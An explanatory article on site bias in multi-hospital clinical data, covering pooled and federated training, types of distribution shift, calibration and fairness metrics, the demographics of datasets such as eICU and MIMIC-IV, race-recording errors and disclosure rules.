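# Site Bias in Multi-Hospital Clinical Data and Its Effect on Pooled and Federated Models

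## What are site bias, pooled models and federated models?

Site bias is the skew in a medical prediction model that arises because the hospitals that supplied its training records differ from one another and, often, from the hospitals where doctors use it. A *site* is one hospital or hospital system that contributes records. Sites differ in their patients' age, sex, ethnicity and severity of illness, in which tests their staff order, and widely in size. When researchers train one model on records from many sites, some hospitals and some kinds of patient influence it far more than others, and patients of kinds that are less common in the records may get worse predictions.

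### Health records and prediction models

An electronic health record is a hospital's digital file on a patient. It holds the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, drugs, vital signs, laboratory results and doctors' notes, and whether the patient went home or died. Staff fill it in to care for patients and bill for that care, rather than for statistical analysis, so it has gaps. Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, predicted death in hospital at 49 hospitals from eICU, a public database of 200,859 intensive care stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They used age, sex, race or ethnicity, the type of intensive care unit, how the patient arrived, and eleven blood tests averaged over the first 24 hours. The most common test was recorded for 89% of stays, but lactate, a marker of severe illness, was recorded for only 26%. The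 gaps are informative, since a doctor who orders no lactate test probably does not think the patient is that ill.

A clinical prediction model is a formula that turns such a record into a probability. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, the reporting guideline for the field, call the facts that go into the formula *predictors* and the event it forecasts the *outcome*. Take death in hospital as the outcome, with 1 for a patient who dies before discharge and 0 for one who leaves alive. The simplest common model, logistic regression, is then

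risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where the x's are the predictors (age, creatinine and so on), the b's are the weight that each one gets, and a sets the baseline. Neural networks replace the weighted sum with something more elaborate. In either case training is a search for the numbers that bring the predicted risks as close as possible to what happened to the patients on file. The measure of closeness is normally an average over records in which every record counts once. A hospital with sixteen times as many records as its neighbor therefore has sixteen times the say.

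### Pooled and federated training

A *pooled* model is a single model trained on the records of all sites, which researchers copy into one database. Some papers call this "centralized" training. Getting the records into one database is difficult. Xu, Glicksberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Federated Learning for Healthcare Informatics* that a hospital can typically see only its own patients' records, and that US privacy law closely regulates who else may see them.

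In *federated learning*, hospitals train a shared model without sharing their records. A server sends the current model to each participating hospital, or *client*, which trains it further on its own records and sends back only the updated model. The server merges the updated models into a new shared model and repeats the cycle, usually for dozens of rounds. The standard merging method, FedAvg, averages the models, weighting each by its client's number of records.

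It is easy to suppose that federation, because nobody hands over any data, also gives each hospital an equal voice. It does not. Xu and colleagues write the quantity that federated training tries to minimize as

F(w) = (n₁/n) F₁(w) + (n₂/n) F₂(w) + … + (n_K/n) F_K(w)

where w stands for the model's numbers, F₁ is the average error on the first hospital's records, n₁ is how many records it has, n is the total and K is the number of hospitals. Multiply out and this is just the average error over all records, which is what pooled training minimizes as well. At the 49 eICU hospitals the two came out level: Tertulino and colleagues scored the pooled model at 0.818 and the best federated one at 0.819, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Federated training can still miss its target when hospitals differ sharply, because averaging separately trained models is not the same operation as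 training on all the data at once.

Three invented hospitals make the arithmetic concrete.

| Hospital | Stays | Share of all stays | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80,000 | 80% | 24,000 (30%) | 56,000 |
| B | 15,000 | 15% | 7,500 (50%) | 7,500 |
| C | 5,000 | 5% | 3,500 (70%) | 1,500 |
| Pool | 100,000 | 100% | 35,000 (35%) | 65,000 |

The percentages of women at the three hospitals average 50%, but the pool is 35% women because A is so large. Although A has the lowest proportion of women, it supplies 24,000 of the 35,000 in the pool, or 69%. A model trained on this pool therefore learns mostly about what happens to women at hospital A.

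### Case mix, target population and shift

The *case mix* of a hospital is the distribution of age, sex, diagnoses and severity among its patients. The *target population* is the patients on whom doctors will use the model. Collins and colleagues advise that training data should ideally represent that population, so whether a dataset is representative depends on its intended use. The pool of A, B and C matches its target if the three hospitals intend to use the model on their combined patients. It is a poor match if doctors will use the model only at C, where 70% of patients are women.

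Statisticians sort the differences between hospitals by which part of the data changes. In *covariate shift*, the patients differ but the same characteristics carry the same risk. For example, one hospital may admit mostly people in their fifties and another mostly people in their eighties, but an eighty-year-old with given blood results is in equal danger at both. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) gives possible examples from eICU, including hospital 443, which has younger patients and more African American patients than usual, and hospital 283, whose patients are older. These demographics show that the patients differ, but we would need outcome data to tell whether patients with the same records face the same risk at both hospitals.

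In *concept shift*, the same recorded characteristics carry different risks at different hospitals. For example, two patients with identical charts may face different risks if only one is in a hospital with round-the-clock specialist cover. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) attributes concept shift to differing standards of care between centers and to factors missing from the dataset, such as genetic alterations in a tumor. Differences in equipment can also cause it. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) imagine a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that fails at a second hospital. The investigators notice that the patient data look different and reweight the records to compensate, but this barely helps because the two hospitals' monitors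 give different readings for the same patient.

In *prevalence shift*, the outcome is more common at one hospital than at another. Across the 49 eICU hospitals, in-hospital death ranged from 5.3% to 17.5% of stays. In the strict version, the records of dying patients look the same everywhere and some hospitals just have more of them, but the risk of death for a given record still differs between hospitals. Suppose that at every hospital 60% of patients who go on to die have high lactate, against 15% of those who survive. Among 1,000 patients at the hospital with the lowest death rate, about 32 of the 53 who die have high lactate, as do about 142 survivors, so a patient with high lactate has an 18% risk of death. At the hospital with the highest rate, 105 patients who die and about 124 survivors have high lactate, so the risk is 46%. The odds of death rise by the same factor, about 3.8, for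 every patient, so multiplying the predicted odds by one constant can correct the whole model, whereas such a simple correction is rarely possible under concept shift.

Real hospitals often differ in more than one of these categories at once, and Butler and colleagues call such mixed shifts "more common than not in healthcare". A gap in death rates is a reason to look further, but it can come from case mix alone. If patients under 65 have a 5% risk of death and older patients 15%, a hospital where a fifth of patients are older will have a death rate of 7%, and one where four fifths are older will have a rate of 13%, with no difference in care or in the risk for patients in the same age group. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that sites with very different outcome rates may also differ in case mix.

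### What it means for a model to do badly

The most widely reported score is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that predicts death, it is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When the AUROC is low, the model often ranks patients in the wrong order, and a deteriorating patient can wait for an intensive care bed or a senior doctor behind a stable one.

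The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Dividing all its predictions by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though every woman with cancer would then appear to be at very low risk.

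*Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. Among patients whom a model gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should have the outcome. Predictions that are too low can leave patients without treatment they need, and predictions that are too high can lead to unnecessary treatment. Tertulino and colleagues found an extreme case of poor calibration using records from a single Boston hospital, where 2.35% of patients died. One federated model, trained after the researchers had added synthetic deaths to the data, reached a respectable AUROC of 0.820 but gave survivors an average death risk of 72%. At an alarm threshold of 50%, it flagged 84% of all patients, and about 3% of those flagged died. Rescaling the probabilities easily corrects this error without changing how patients are ranked, but a study that reported only the AUROC would have missed it.

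The *false negative rate* is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model fails to flag at a chosen threshold. Among 894 women seen between 2015 and 2019, 434 had a malignant tumor, and at a threshold of 10% the ADNEX model flagged 414 of them. It missed the other 20, a false negative rate of 4.6%, and would have steered each of them toward too limited an operation. It also flagged 164 of the 460 women with benign tumors, a false positive rate of 36%. Van Calster and colleagues derive such thresholds from the relative harm of the two mistakes. A threshold of 10% implies that doctors will accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer they treat properly. The false negative rate also depends on calibration. If a model's estimated risks are too low, more patients with the outcome fall below a fixed threshold and the rate rises, even if the model ranks patients just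 as well.

*Equalized odds* brings in groups of patients. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare*, state it as two equations. For groups a and b,

P(flagged | died, a) = P(flagged | died, b)

P(flagged | survived, a) = P(flagged | survived, b)

which amounts to equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. If a model misses 20% of the deaths among women and 10% among men, a woman who is going to die is twice as likely as a man to go without the extra attention that a warning would have brought. With several hospitals there is a further choice, between checking the equations inside each hospital and checking them over all patients together.

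Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) examined 63 fairness measures in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* and rated equalized odds "inadvisable despite being widely used". They object that combining two error rates into one figure makes the result impossible to interpret. They add that when the outcome is more common in one group, a model cannot in general satisfy equalized odds and also make its flags equally likely to be correct in both groups. They are more tolerant of the separate error rates, provided that researchers report them together and justify the threshold. When reading the many studies that use equalized odds anyway, it therefore seems better to look at the gap between groups in each error rate than at the combined score.

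### Three meanings of "bias"

Writers on medical AI use "bias" to mean at least three things, and switching between these meanings within an argument leads to errors.

Bias can mean an unrepresentative sample. The pool of A, B and C is 35% women, so it is biased in this sense for any target population that is half women. One can know this before training a model.

It can also mean systematic error in the recorded data. A well-known example is a US model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. According to Matos and colleagues, its developers used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so less money was spent on them, and the model underestimated how ill they were. A perfectly representative sample would have contained the same error, and collecting more data of the same kind would have made the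 estimates more precise without correcting it.

The third meaning of bias is unequal performance between groups. The 2026 review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* uses the word this way, to mean systematic differences in accuracy or calibration by race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. Detecting this bias requires a finished model and outcomes for each group.

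An unrepresentative sample sometimes leads to unequal performance. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, from 2023, cites chest X-ray classifiers that did better for whichever sex was more strongly represented in training. It also cautions that similar amounts of data do not guarantee similar performance, and that a model need not perform badly for a scarce group. The eICU results support the first of these cautions. Tertulino and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.788 for patients aged 65 or over and 0.839 for younger patients, although older patients are not scarce in the dataset, which has a mean age of 63.

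A model can also score better for a minority group than for the majority. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (2026) examines a model that predicted which patients would still be taking opioids long after surgery. Black patients made up less than 5% of the sample, and the model scored substantially better for them than for White patients. The gap shrank when the researchers compared Black and White patients with matching characteristics, and the same happened with a second model. Part of the apparent advantage therefore came from the characteristics of the Black patients in the sample, so a good score for a small group is weak evidence that the model works well for that group.

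Whether a shortage of one group's records makes its predictions worse depends on whether the groups differ in how their records relate to their risk, and whether the model can express the difference. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) note in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* that with unlimited data and some overlap between populations, a correct model would recover the right risks whatever the case mix, but with finite data the fit is best where most of the records lie. Suppose a certain blood result means a 10% risk of death for men and 20% for women, is equally common in both, and the model leaves out sex. Trained on A, B and C together, where 65% of the patients are men, the model predicts a risk of about 13.5% (0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 20%), which is a little too high for the men and much too low for the women. If the result meant the same risk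 for both sexes, the shortage of women would have almost no effect on their predictions.

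## Whose patients are in multi-hospital datasets?

Most of the data used to train clinical models come from a few countries and, within the United States, often from a few states. Whether this harms a model depends on the patients it is meant for. Counts of who is in the datasets are also inexact, because reviewers count different things and hospitals often record a patient's race wrongly.

### Countries and states

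Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz surveyed 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that trained deep-learning models (large neural networks) on US patients to make diagnoses, typically from medical images (*Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, 2020). In 56 of the studies, they could tell which state at least one group of patients came from. Of these, 22 used patients from California, 15 from Massachusetts, 14 from New York, five from Pennsylvania and one from Texas. Thirty-four states, including Florida, supplied none. *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020), an article from the researchers' university, Stanford, reports that 71% of the 56 studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60% used patients from those three states only.

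The 71% excludes 18 studies that could not be assigned to particular states because they used only groups spread over several states, such as patients from industry trials. Including them lowers the share to about 54%. The survey counted studies rather than patients, and it did not test whether any model did worse in the missing states.

Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022), in *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, made a similar count worldwide. They drew two random samples of 300 from 7,314 clinical AI papers published in 2019 and looked up which country each paper's data came from. Among the 505 papers that named a country, the most common sources were the United States (40.8%), China (13.7%) and the United Kingdom (6.7%). Two papers used African data, one from Zambia and one from South Africa.

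These percentages are only approximate. The US share was 48.8% in one sample and 32.7% in the other. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, so the two samples were probably labelled by different rules. One sample also lists four datasets from North Korea, which presumably should be South Korea. It seems safer to say that the US supplied between a third and a half of the datasets. About 2% of the papers dealt with intensive care, compared with 40% for radiology.

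China has a larger share in newer counts. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a 2025 review of 390 studies, traces 32% of models to China, Taiwan or Hong Kong, 22% to the European Union and 18% to the United States. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, found a similar order among AI tools already in clinical use. Of the 164 studies that gave a location, 47 included patients from China, 31 from the US and none from a low-income country. Their search ended in January 2024, and they counted the patients hospitals used the tools on, who may differ from the patients in the training data.

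Part of the apparent shift may come from what each review counts. In the 2019 papers, authors at Chinese institutions (24%) already outnumbered authors at US ones (18%), even though US datasets outnumbered Chinese ones three to one. A likely reason is that several large US databases are free to any qualified researcher, so teams elsewhere train on American patients. Research on doctors' notes also often uses US data. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* lists US data in 19 of 30 studies, and half of the 30 dealt with intensive care, the specialty of the best-known free databases. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (2026) cites a count of public clinical text datasets in which none of those with a reported origin came from Africa or Oceania.

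### eICU and MIMIC-IV

Two of those free databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV, recur throughout research on differences between hospitals. All 208 hospitals in eICU used a remote-monitoring service from Philips, a maker of hospital equipment, through which off-site staff watch over intensive care patients, so hospitals without that service are absent. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) gives the breakdown by hospital size, and the last column here is calculated from its figures by division.

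| Beds | Hospitals | Share of hospitals | Share of stays | Stays per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 46 | 22% | 6% | 274 |
| 100 to 249 | 62 | 30% | 21% | 677 |
| 250 to 499 | 35 | 17% | 23% | 1,306 |
| 500 or more | 23 | 11% | 37% | 3,274 |
| Unknown | 42 | 20% | 13% | 602 |

The 23 largest hospitals contributed more stays than the 108 smallest, so in ordinary training a hospital with 500 or more beds has, on average, about twelve times the influence of one with fewer than 100. Teaching hospitals make up 9% of the hospitals and account for 26% of the stays.

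The regional mix in eICU is nearly the reverse of that in the 2020 count, which California, Massachusetts and New York dominated. The Northeast supplies only 7% of eICU stays, although about 17% of Americans live there. The Midwest supplies 33%, the South 30% and the West 23%. The remaining 7% come from 26 hospitals whose region is unknown, and even if all of them were in the Northeast, its share would reach only 14%. A model trained on eICU therefore has different regional gaps from one trained on a typical academic dataset from Boston or New York, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

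By ethnicity, 77% of eICU stays are Caucasian, 11% African American, 3.7% Hispanic and 1.6% Asian. Men account for 54%. The Hispanic share is about a fifth of the national share of about 18.6%. Age probably explains some of this gap, because the median age in eICU is 65 and older Americans are less often Hispanic than younger ones. The database also has a single field for race and ethnicity, so a patient can be recorded as Hispanic or Caucasian but not both, which probably explains some more. Together they are unlikely to explain all of it. A study that splits the 7,464 Hispanic stays among 208 hospitals has about 36 per hospital on average, too few to measure how well a model works for Hispanic patients at most of them.

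MIMIC-IV covers one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with 546,028 adult stays from 2008 to 2022. It can't show differences between hospitals, but researchers who lack multi-hospital data sometimes treat parts of it as separate sites. Tertulino and colleagues did this with 12 care units to compare the design with their eICU study. The Emergency Department supplied 78.7% of the stays in the Boston simulation, whereas the largest of the 49 eICU hospitals supplied 5.5%. Death rates ranged from 0.3% to 20.3% across the Boston units, a wider spread than among the eICU hospitals. A federation simulated inside one hospital can therefore have more uneven site sizes and death rates than one built from separate hospitals, even though all its patients share the same laboratory, software and city.

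### Larger networks and the census

Companies and governments have built much bigger collections. Epic's Cosmos combines records from health systems that use the company's software. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation* compares the 298 million US patients in Cosmos with the census. All of Us, a research program of the US National Institutes of Health, recruits volunteers, with an emphasis on groups that earlier medical research neglected. *Associations between healthcare utilization and access and diabetic retinopathy complications* compares 302,601 of the program's adult participants with the 2020 population.

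| | Cosmos | US population (Cosmos comparison) | All of Us | US population (All of Us comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.1% | 75.4% | 54.1% | 62.7% |
| Black | 16.3% | 16.4% | 22.0% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 15.6% | 18.7% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| Female | 52.5% | 50.8% | 61.6% | 50.8% |

The two columns for the US population differ by almost 13 points in the share of Americans who are White. In the Cosmos comparison, the racial categories add up to more than 100%, so people who report two races evidently count in both. In the All of Us comparison, they add up to exactly 100%, with a large "other" group that probably includes people of mixed race. A dataset in which 14% of patients are Black would underrepresent Black people relative to one column and overrepresent them relative to the other. Anyone who calls a dataset representative needs to state which population figures they used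 and how they counted people with more than one race.

By its own measure, Cosmos is close to the US population, with some exceptions. Asian people make up 4.9% of Cosmos patients but 8.6% of the population, and American Indian or Alaska Native people make up 1.0% of patients but 2.5% of the population. Some of the missing patients may be recorded as "other", a category that covers 12.6% of Cosmos but 2.2% of the census. Cosmos also slightly overrepresents better-off areas. The Social Vulnerability Index ranks US neighborhoods on poverty, housing and similar disadvantages, and the most vulnerable quarter of the scale includes 22.6% of Cosmos patients, compared with 25.0% of the population.

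A study can have an unrepresentative sample even when it draws on a representative database. *Epidemiology of Cancer‐Associated Venous Thromboembolism Across the United States* took 1.6 million newly diagnosed cancer patients from a nationwide records network and found White patients over-represented and Asian and Hispanic patients under-represented relative to national estimates. Some of this imbalance is expected, because cancer mostly affects older people and older Americans are more often White. But a researcher could not have seen it in the figures for the whole database.

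All of Us differs from the national population by design. The share of its participants who are Black is nearly double the national share, which helps researchers who need precise estimates for Black patients. It also has many more women than men, probably because it relies on volunteers.

The short scores and checklists that doctors already use were also developed on skewed samples of patients. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined 690 of these instruments on the medical website MDCalc. Participants in the original studies were 73% White and 55% male, and men outnumbered women in 242 of the 374 studies compared by sex. Relative to the US population, White participants were overrepresented and Latino participants underrepresented. However, 31% of the instruments' authors worked in Europe, so many of the instruments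 were not intended for the US population.

### Two Chicago systems and one in Boston

National averages don't show how much neighboring hospitals differ. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) compares pooled, federated and local training on 122,251 intensive care patients from three sources. Two of them, the University of Chicago Medical Center and the multi-hospital system Northwestern Medicine, are in the Chicago area. The third is MIMIC-IV. The dataset includes each patient's first hospital stay, provided that it lasted more than 24 hours and the patient reached intensive care within the first 24.

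| | Patients | Mean age | Female | White | African American | Asian | Other race | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | 22,000 | 56.8 | 41% | 31% | 55% | 2% | 13% | 7% |
| Northwestern | 65,756 | 63.2 | 44% | 74% | 12% | 4% | 10% | 9% |
| MIMIC-IV | 34,495 | 62.7 | 42% | 65% | 7% | 3% | 25% | 3% |
| All three | 122,251 | 61.9 | 43% | 64% | 18% | 3% | 15% | 7% |

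The patients of the two Chicago systems differ from each other far more than Northwestern's differ from Boston's. More than half of the University of Chicago's patients are African American, compared with about one in eight at Northwestern, and the University of Chicago's patients are six years younger on average. The proportion of women hardly varies. If a model performs differently at the University of Chicago, the difference could come from age, race, illness or the hospital's own practices, and we cannot tell which from the table.

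African American patients make up 18% of the combined dataset, which is above their national share by either measure. But about 54% of them come from the University of Chicago, which supplies 18% of all the patients. Without it, the African American share of the pool would drop to about 10%. A pooled model therefore learns about African American patients largely from one medical center.

### How eligibility rules remove small hospitals

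Researchers rarely use every hospital in a database. A site with only a handful of deaths has too few to train a mortality model well or to test whether it works there. Tertulino and colleagues therefore included an eICU hospital only if it had at least 100 in-hospital deaths, which left the smallest site with about 65 deaths for training and 25 for testing. They preferred this rule to a minimum number of stays because a large unit can have almost no deaths, as in one Boston care unit with a single death in 20,337 stays.

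The rule kept 49 of 207 hospitals and 99,987 of their 164,322 stays (61%). This count leaves out the 208th hospital, which had only 13 stays, none with a recorded outcome. The 158 excluded hospitals averaged about 400 stays each, compared with about 2,000 for those kept. A stricter threshold of 200 deaths would have kept 17 hospitals.

Requiring a minimum number of deaths makes large hospitals and those with sicker patients more likely to qualify. At the highest death rate among the 49 hospitals, 17.5%, a hospital reaches 100 deaths after about 570 stays. At the lowest, 5.3%, it takes almost 1,900. The eICU hospitals with under 100 beds average 274 intensive care stays, or about 27 deaths at a 10% death rate, so few of them can have qualified.

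These numbers are small partly because Philips and MIT published only a random sample of the stays in Philips's archive, keeping each hospital's share of the total. A hospital with fewer than 100 deaths in eICU may actually have had more than 100.

The number of hospitals left out varies from study to study. The eICU database covers 208 hospitals, but among the earlier federated studies of it that Tertulino and colleagues review, one used 50, another 31, another 20 and another 7, so their results can't be assumed to hold across all 208. The 49 hospitals differ from eICU as a whole in the kind of hospital included, but hardly in patients' sex, with women accounting for 45.6% of stays at the 49 and 46.0% overall.

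Researchers can avoid discarding small sites by pooling them. In one variant, Tertulino and colleagues combined the 158 remaining hospitals into a single extra client. This keeps those hospitals' patients in training, but researchers can't tell from the combined results how the model performs at any one hospital.

### Errors in recorded race and ethnicity

All the racial percentages above depend on what someone entered in a patient's record. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) collects evidence that these entries are often missing or wrong. In one New York City health system with 2.5 million patients, 57.9% had no race or ethnicity on file. Among patients there who entered their own, 66.5% chose a different category from the one in their record. In a survey at two New York clinics, 33% and 22% of patients described themselves differently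 from the clinic's database. Staff often feel uncomfortable asking, and some clerks guess from a patient's surname or appearance.

Tsalidis and colleagues describe a study of patients who had each been admitted to two different hospitals. The hospitals' records usually agreed on who was White and who was Black, but agreement was very low for every other category. Counts of Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander patients are therefore the least reliable, and these groups are also the smallest in most datasets.

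Mostafavi, in *Racial and ethnic designation inaccuracies in children's medical records*, reports that three Michigan health systems had recorded children's race wrongly in 22% to 59% of cases and their ethnicity wrongly in 5% to 35%. *Same ER. Same patient. Different visit. Different race and ethnicity?*, an article from IHPI, a University of Michigan health policy institute, reports that among patients who went to the same emergency department more than once, the recorded race or ethnicity changed for only 1.7% of adults and 7% of children. If staff carry an old entry forward from visit to visit, the record will be consistent even when it is wrong, so a stable record is weak evidence of an accurate one.

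Combining hospitals' data adds a further problem because each hospital has its own list of race and ethnicity categories. Tsalidis and colleagues worked on CHoRUS, a federally funded project that is building a dataset from the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients at several sites. Some sites used over 100 subcategories of ethnicity. Some had a "multiracial" option, while others let patients tick every race that applied, so the same person could be recorded as multiracial at one site and as both Black and White at another.

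Such errors can distort a fairness check. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients are Asian, that staff record 30% of them as something else, and that they wrongly record 2% of the other 9,500 as Asian. The dataset then shows 540 Asian patients, or 5.4%, close to the true 5%. But 190 of the 540, more than a third, are not Asian. Suppose also that a model misses 30% of deaths among Asian patients and 20% among everyone else, and that death is equally common in both groups. The measured miss rates will be about 26.5% and 20.2%, so a real gap of 10 points will appear to be about 6. Random misrecording tends to make a model look fairer than it is, even when the overall count is nearly right.

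Some comparisons hold despite the uncertainty. In the Burkhart table, a quarter of MIMIC-IV patients have "other" as their race. Even if all of them were African American, the African American share of MIMIC-IV would be 32%, still far below the University of Chicago's 55%. The difference between MIMIC-IV (7%) and Northwestern (12%) is much less certain, because correcting the recorded race of a modest number of patients could eliminate it.

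### What developers must disclose

Many studies do not report the sex or ethnicity of the patients in their training data. In *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, 84% of the studies reviewed worldwide gave no ethnic breakdown and 31% gave no figures for sex. Among US studies, the rates were 44% and 23%. Reporting is also sparse for commercial products. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a review of 692 AI devices that the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the public summaries gave patients' race or ethnicity, and only 0.9% of the devices came with any information on income or social status.

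Tsalidis and colleagues summarize Article 10(3) of the European Union's AI Act as requiring that the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk AI system be as representative, error-free and complete as possible. Article 10(4) adds that the data must reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. If a hospital in Poland used a model trained on eICU, it would be unclear under both clauses whether eICU's US patients were representative enough. Neither clause requires the maker to publish a breakdown by hospital, and for AI in medical devices the duties begin in August 2027 at the earliest.

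US rules have concentrated on disclosure to buyers. HTI-1, a federal rule from December 2023, required makers of certified record software to supply a fixed list of facts, called "source attributes", about the predictive models they provide. The list includes how demographically representative the training data were and how relevant they were to the setting of use. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded health care. A 2024 regulation under it required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools that take race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. That search would miss a model that doesn't use race as an input but was trained on a population with hardly any Black patients.

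These US requirements are now being narrowed, according to *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, November 2026), which advises hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors directly and provides model contract clauses and a checklist to complete before purchase. This puts the burden on buyers, and small hospitals, which are the most likely to be missing from training data, have less bargaining power than large ones.

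The STANDING Together recommendations, a 2024 international consensus with no legal force, deal most directly with datasets. They call on publishers of health data to describe who is in a dataset, who may be missing and how staff assigned categories such as ethnicity. *Training Data Tell Us a Lot* (2025) argues that descriptions of training data have practical uses: doctors and patients can judge whom a tool is likely to serve, and evaluators can decide which tools to test first. It concedes that such descriptions cannot replace testing. For a multi-hospital model, the description is much more useful if it lists each hospital separately, because a single pooled percentage would hide the difference between 55% and 7% in the Chicago and Boston data.

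## Why do records differ from one hospital to another?

The patients in the Chicago and Boston data differed before they reached a hospital. Their records also differ because of what staff did after the patients arrived, including deciding whom to admit and choosing billing codes.

### From home to an intensive care bed

Most people use a hospital that is close to home and takes their insurance. *Use of hospitals in the New York City Metropolitan Region, by race* (2022) adds that some choose one for its language, culture or religion. These choices give each hospital its own mix of ages, illnesses and incomes, which causes covariate shift unless the patients also differ in something important that isn't in the record. For instance, Tertulino and colleagues' predictors included nothing about income or insurance. If poorer patients recover less well than other patients with the same blood test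 results, a hospital with many poor patients will show concept shift.

Some patients are transferred from another hospital. *Predicting Mortality in Low-Income Country ICUs* (2016) found that 72% of patients in Rwandan intensive care units had come from district hospitals, where they had typically spent a day. Treatment before transfer can improve a patient's blood results more than it improves their outlook. Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, warn that transferred patients can therefore do worse than their data suggest, a problem known as lead-time bias. It is a form of concept shift, and recording where each patient came from reduces it.

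Hospitals also differ in whom they send to intensive care. *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission* (2024) covers 83,346 patients on ventilators in 546 Japanese hospitals. The share who went to intensive care ranged from 0% to 100%, mainly because 346 of the hospitals, which treated about a quarter of the patients, had no intensive care beds. A database of intensive care stays would miss nearly all of those patients. *Applying journey mapping and human-centered design to improve critical care delivery* (2025) cites evidence that hospital culture and habits, unrelated to how ill the patients are, also contribute significantly to differences in admission rates.

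A unit that admits many mild cases will have a low death rate, which looks like prevalence shift. The choice of which patients to admit can also cause concept shift. If a unit with few beds takes only the patients who look worst to an experienced doctor, some of what the doctor saw will not be in the chart, and patients there will be in more danger than patients with identical charts elsewhere.

### What a missing test means

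Doctors' habits in ordering tests vary by hospital, even for a single disease. Snyder, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Electrolyte Testing Variability Among Critically Ill Children With Viral Bronchiolitis*, examined 23,776 intensive care stays by children under two with this chest infection at 43 US hospitals. They left out children on ventilators, who often have routine blood tests. The share of stays with at least one test of blood salts ranged from 47% to 100% across hospitals. After the researchers adjusted for severity, length of stay and other patient characteristics, differences between hospitals accounted for 32% of the remaining variation. Their severity measure came from administrative data, so some of that 32% may reflect illness it did not capture.

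Whether a doctor orders a test is evidence about the patient, as with the missing lactate results in eICU. Statisticians call this *informative missingness*, and *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (2020) gives the example of cholesterol tests that family doctors skip when the risk seems low.

Records reflect doctors' decisions about testing as well as patients' health, and the effect can be large. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 laboratory tests. For 233 of the tests, having an order on file was significantly related to whether the patient was alive three years later, regardless of the result and after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 118 of the 174 tests that improved predictions, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. Of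 patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm, because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night.

Developers can use doctors' test-ordering decisions to improve a model's predictions. In *Preserving Informative Presence* (2025), an early-warning model based on age and five vital signs had an AUROC of 0.831. Adding whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, raised it to 0.849.

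The meaning of a missing test depends on local habits. Two hospitals might have identical patients, 1,000 at each, of whom 100 die. At the first, doctors order a lactate test only for the 300 patients who worry them, and 80 of those die. The other 700 have a 2.9% risk of death. The second hospital tests everyone by protocol, but the laboratory loses 100 samples at random, so patients without a result have a 10% risk. A model trained at the first hospital would put that risk at 2.9%. This is concept shift, even though the patients and their treatment are the same. Leaving out information about which tests are missing does not fully solve the problem, because software usually fills the gap with a standard value, and a model can learn the risk associated with that value.

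Agniel and colleagues accept that a model built on such signals might be useful only at their two hospitals. Later evidence is less discouraging. Singh and colleagues trained a neural network to detect sepsis on 20,336 patients from one US hospital system and tested it on 20,000 from another. When the network used data from each patient's whole stay, adding flags for which measurements staff had taken raised its AUROC at the second system from 0.889 to 0.907. Some of the signal evidently carried over between systems, presumably because doctors everywhere test sicker patients more. When the network predicted hour by hour, as it would at the bedside, the flags lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.766 to 0.757.

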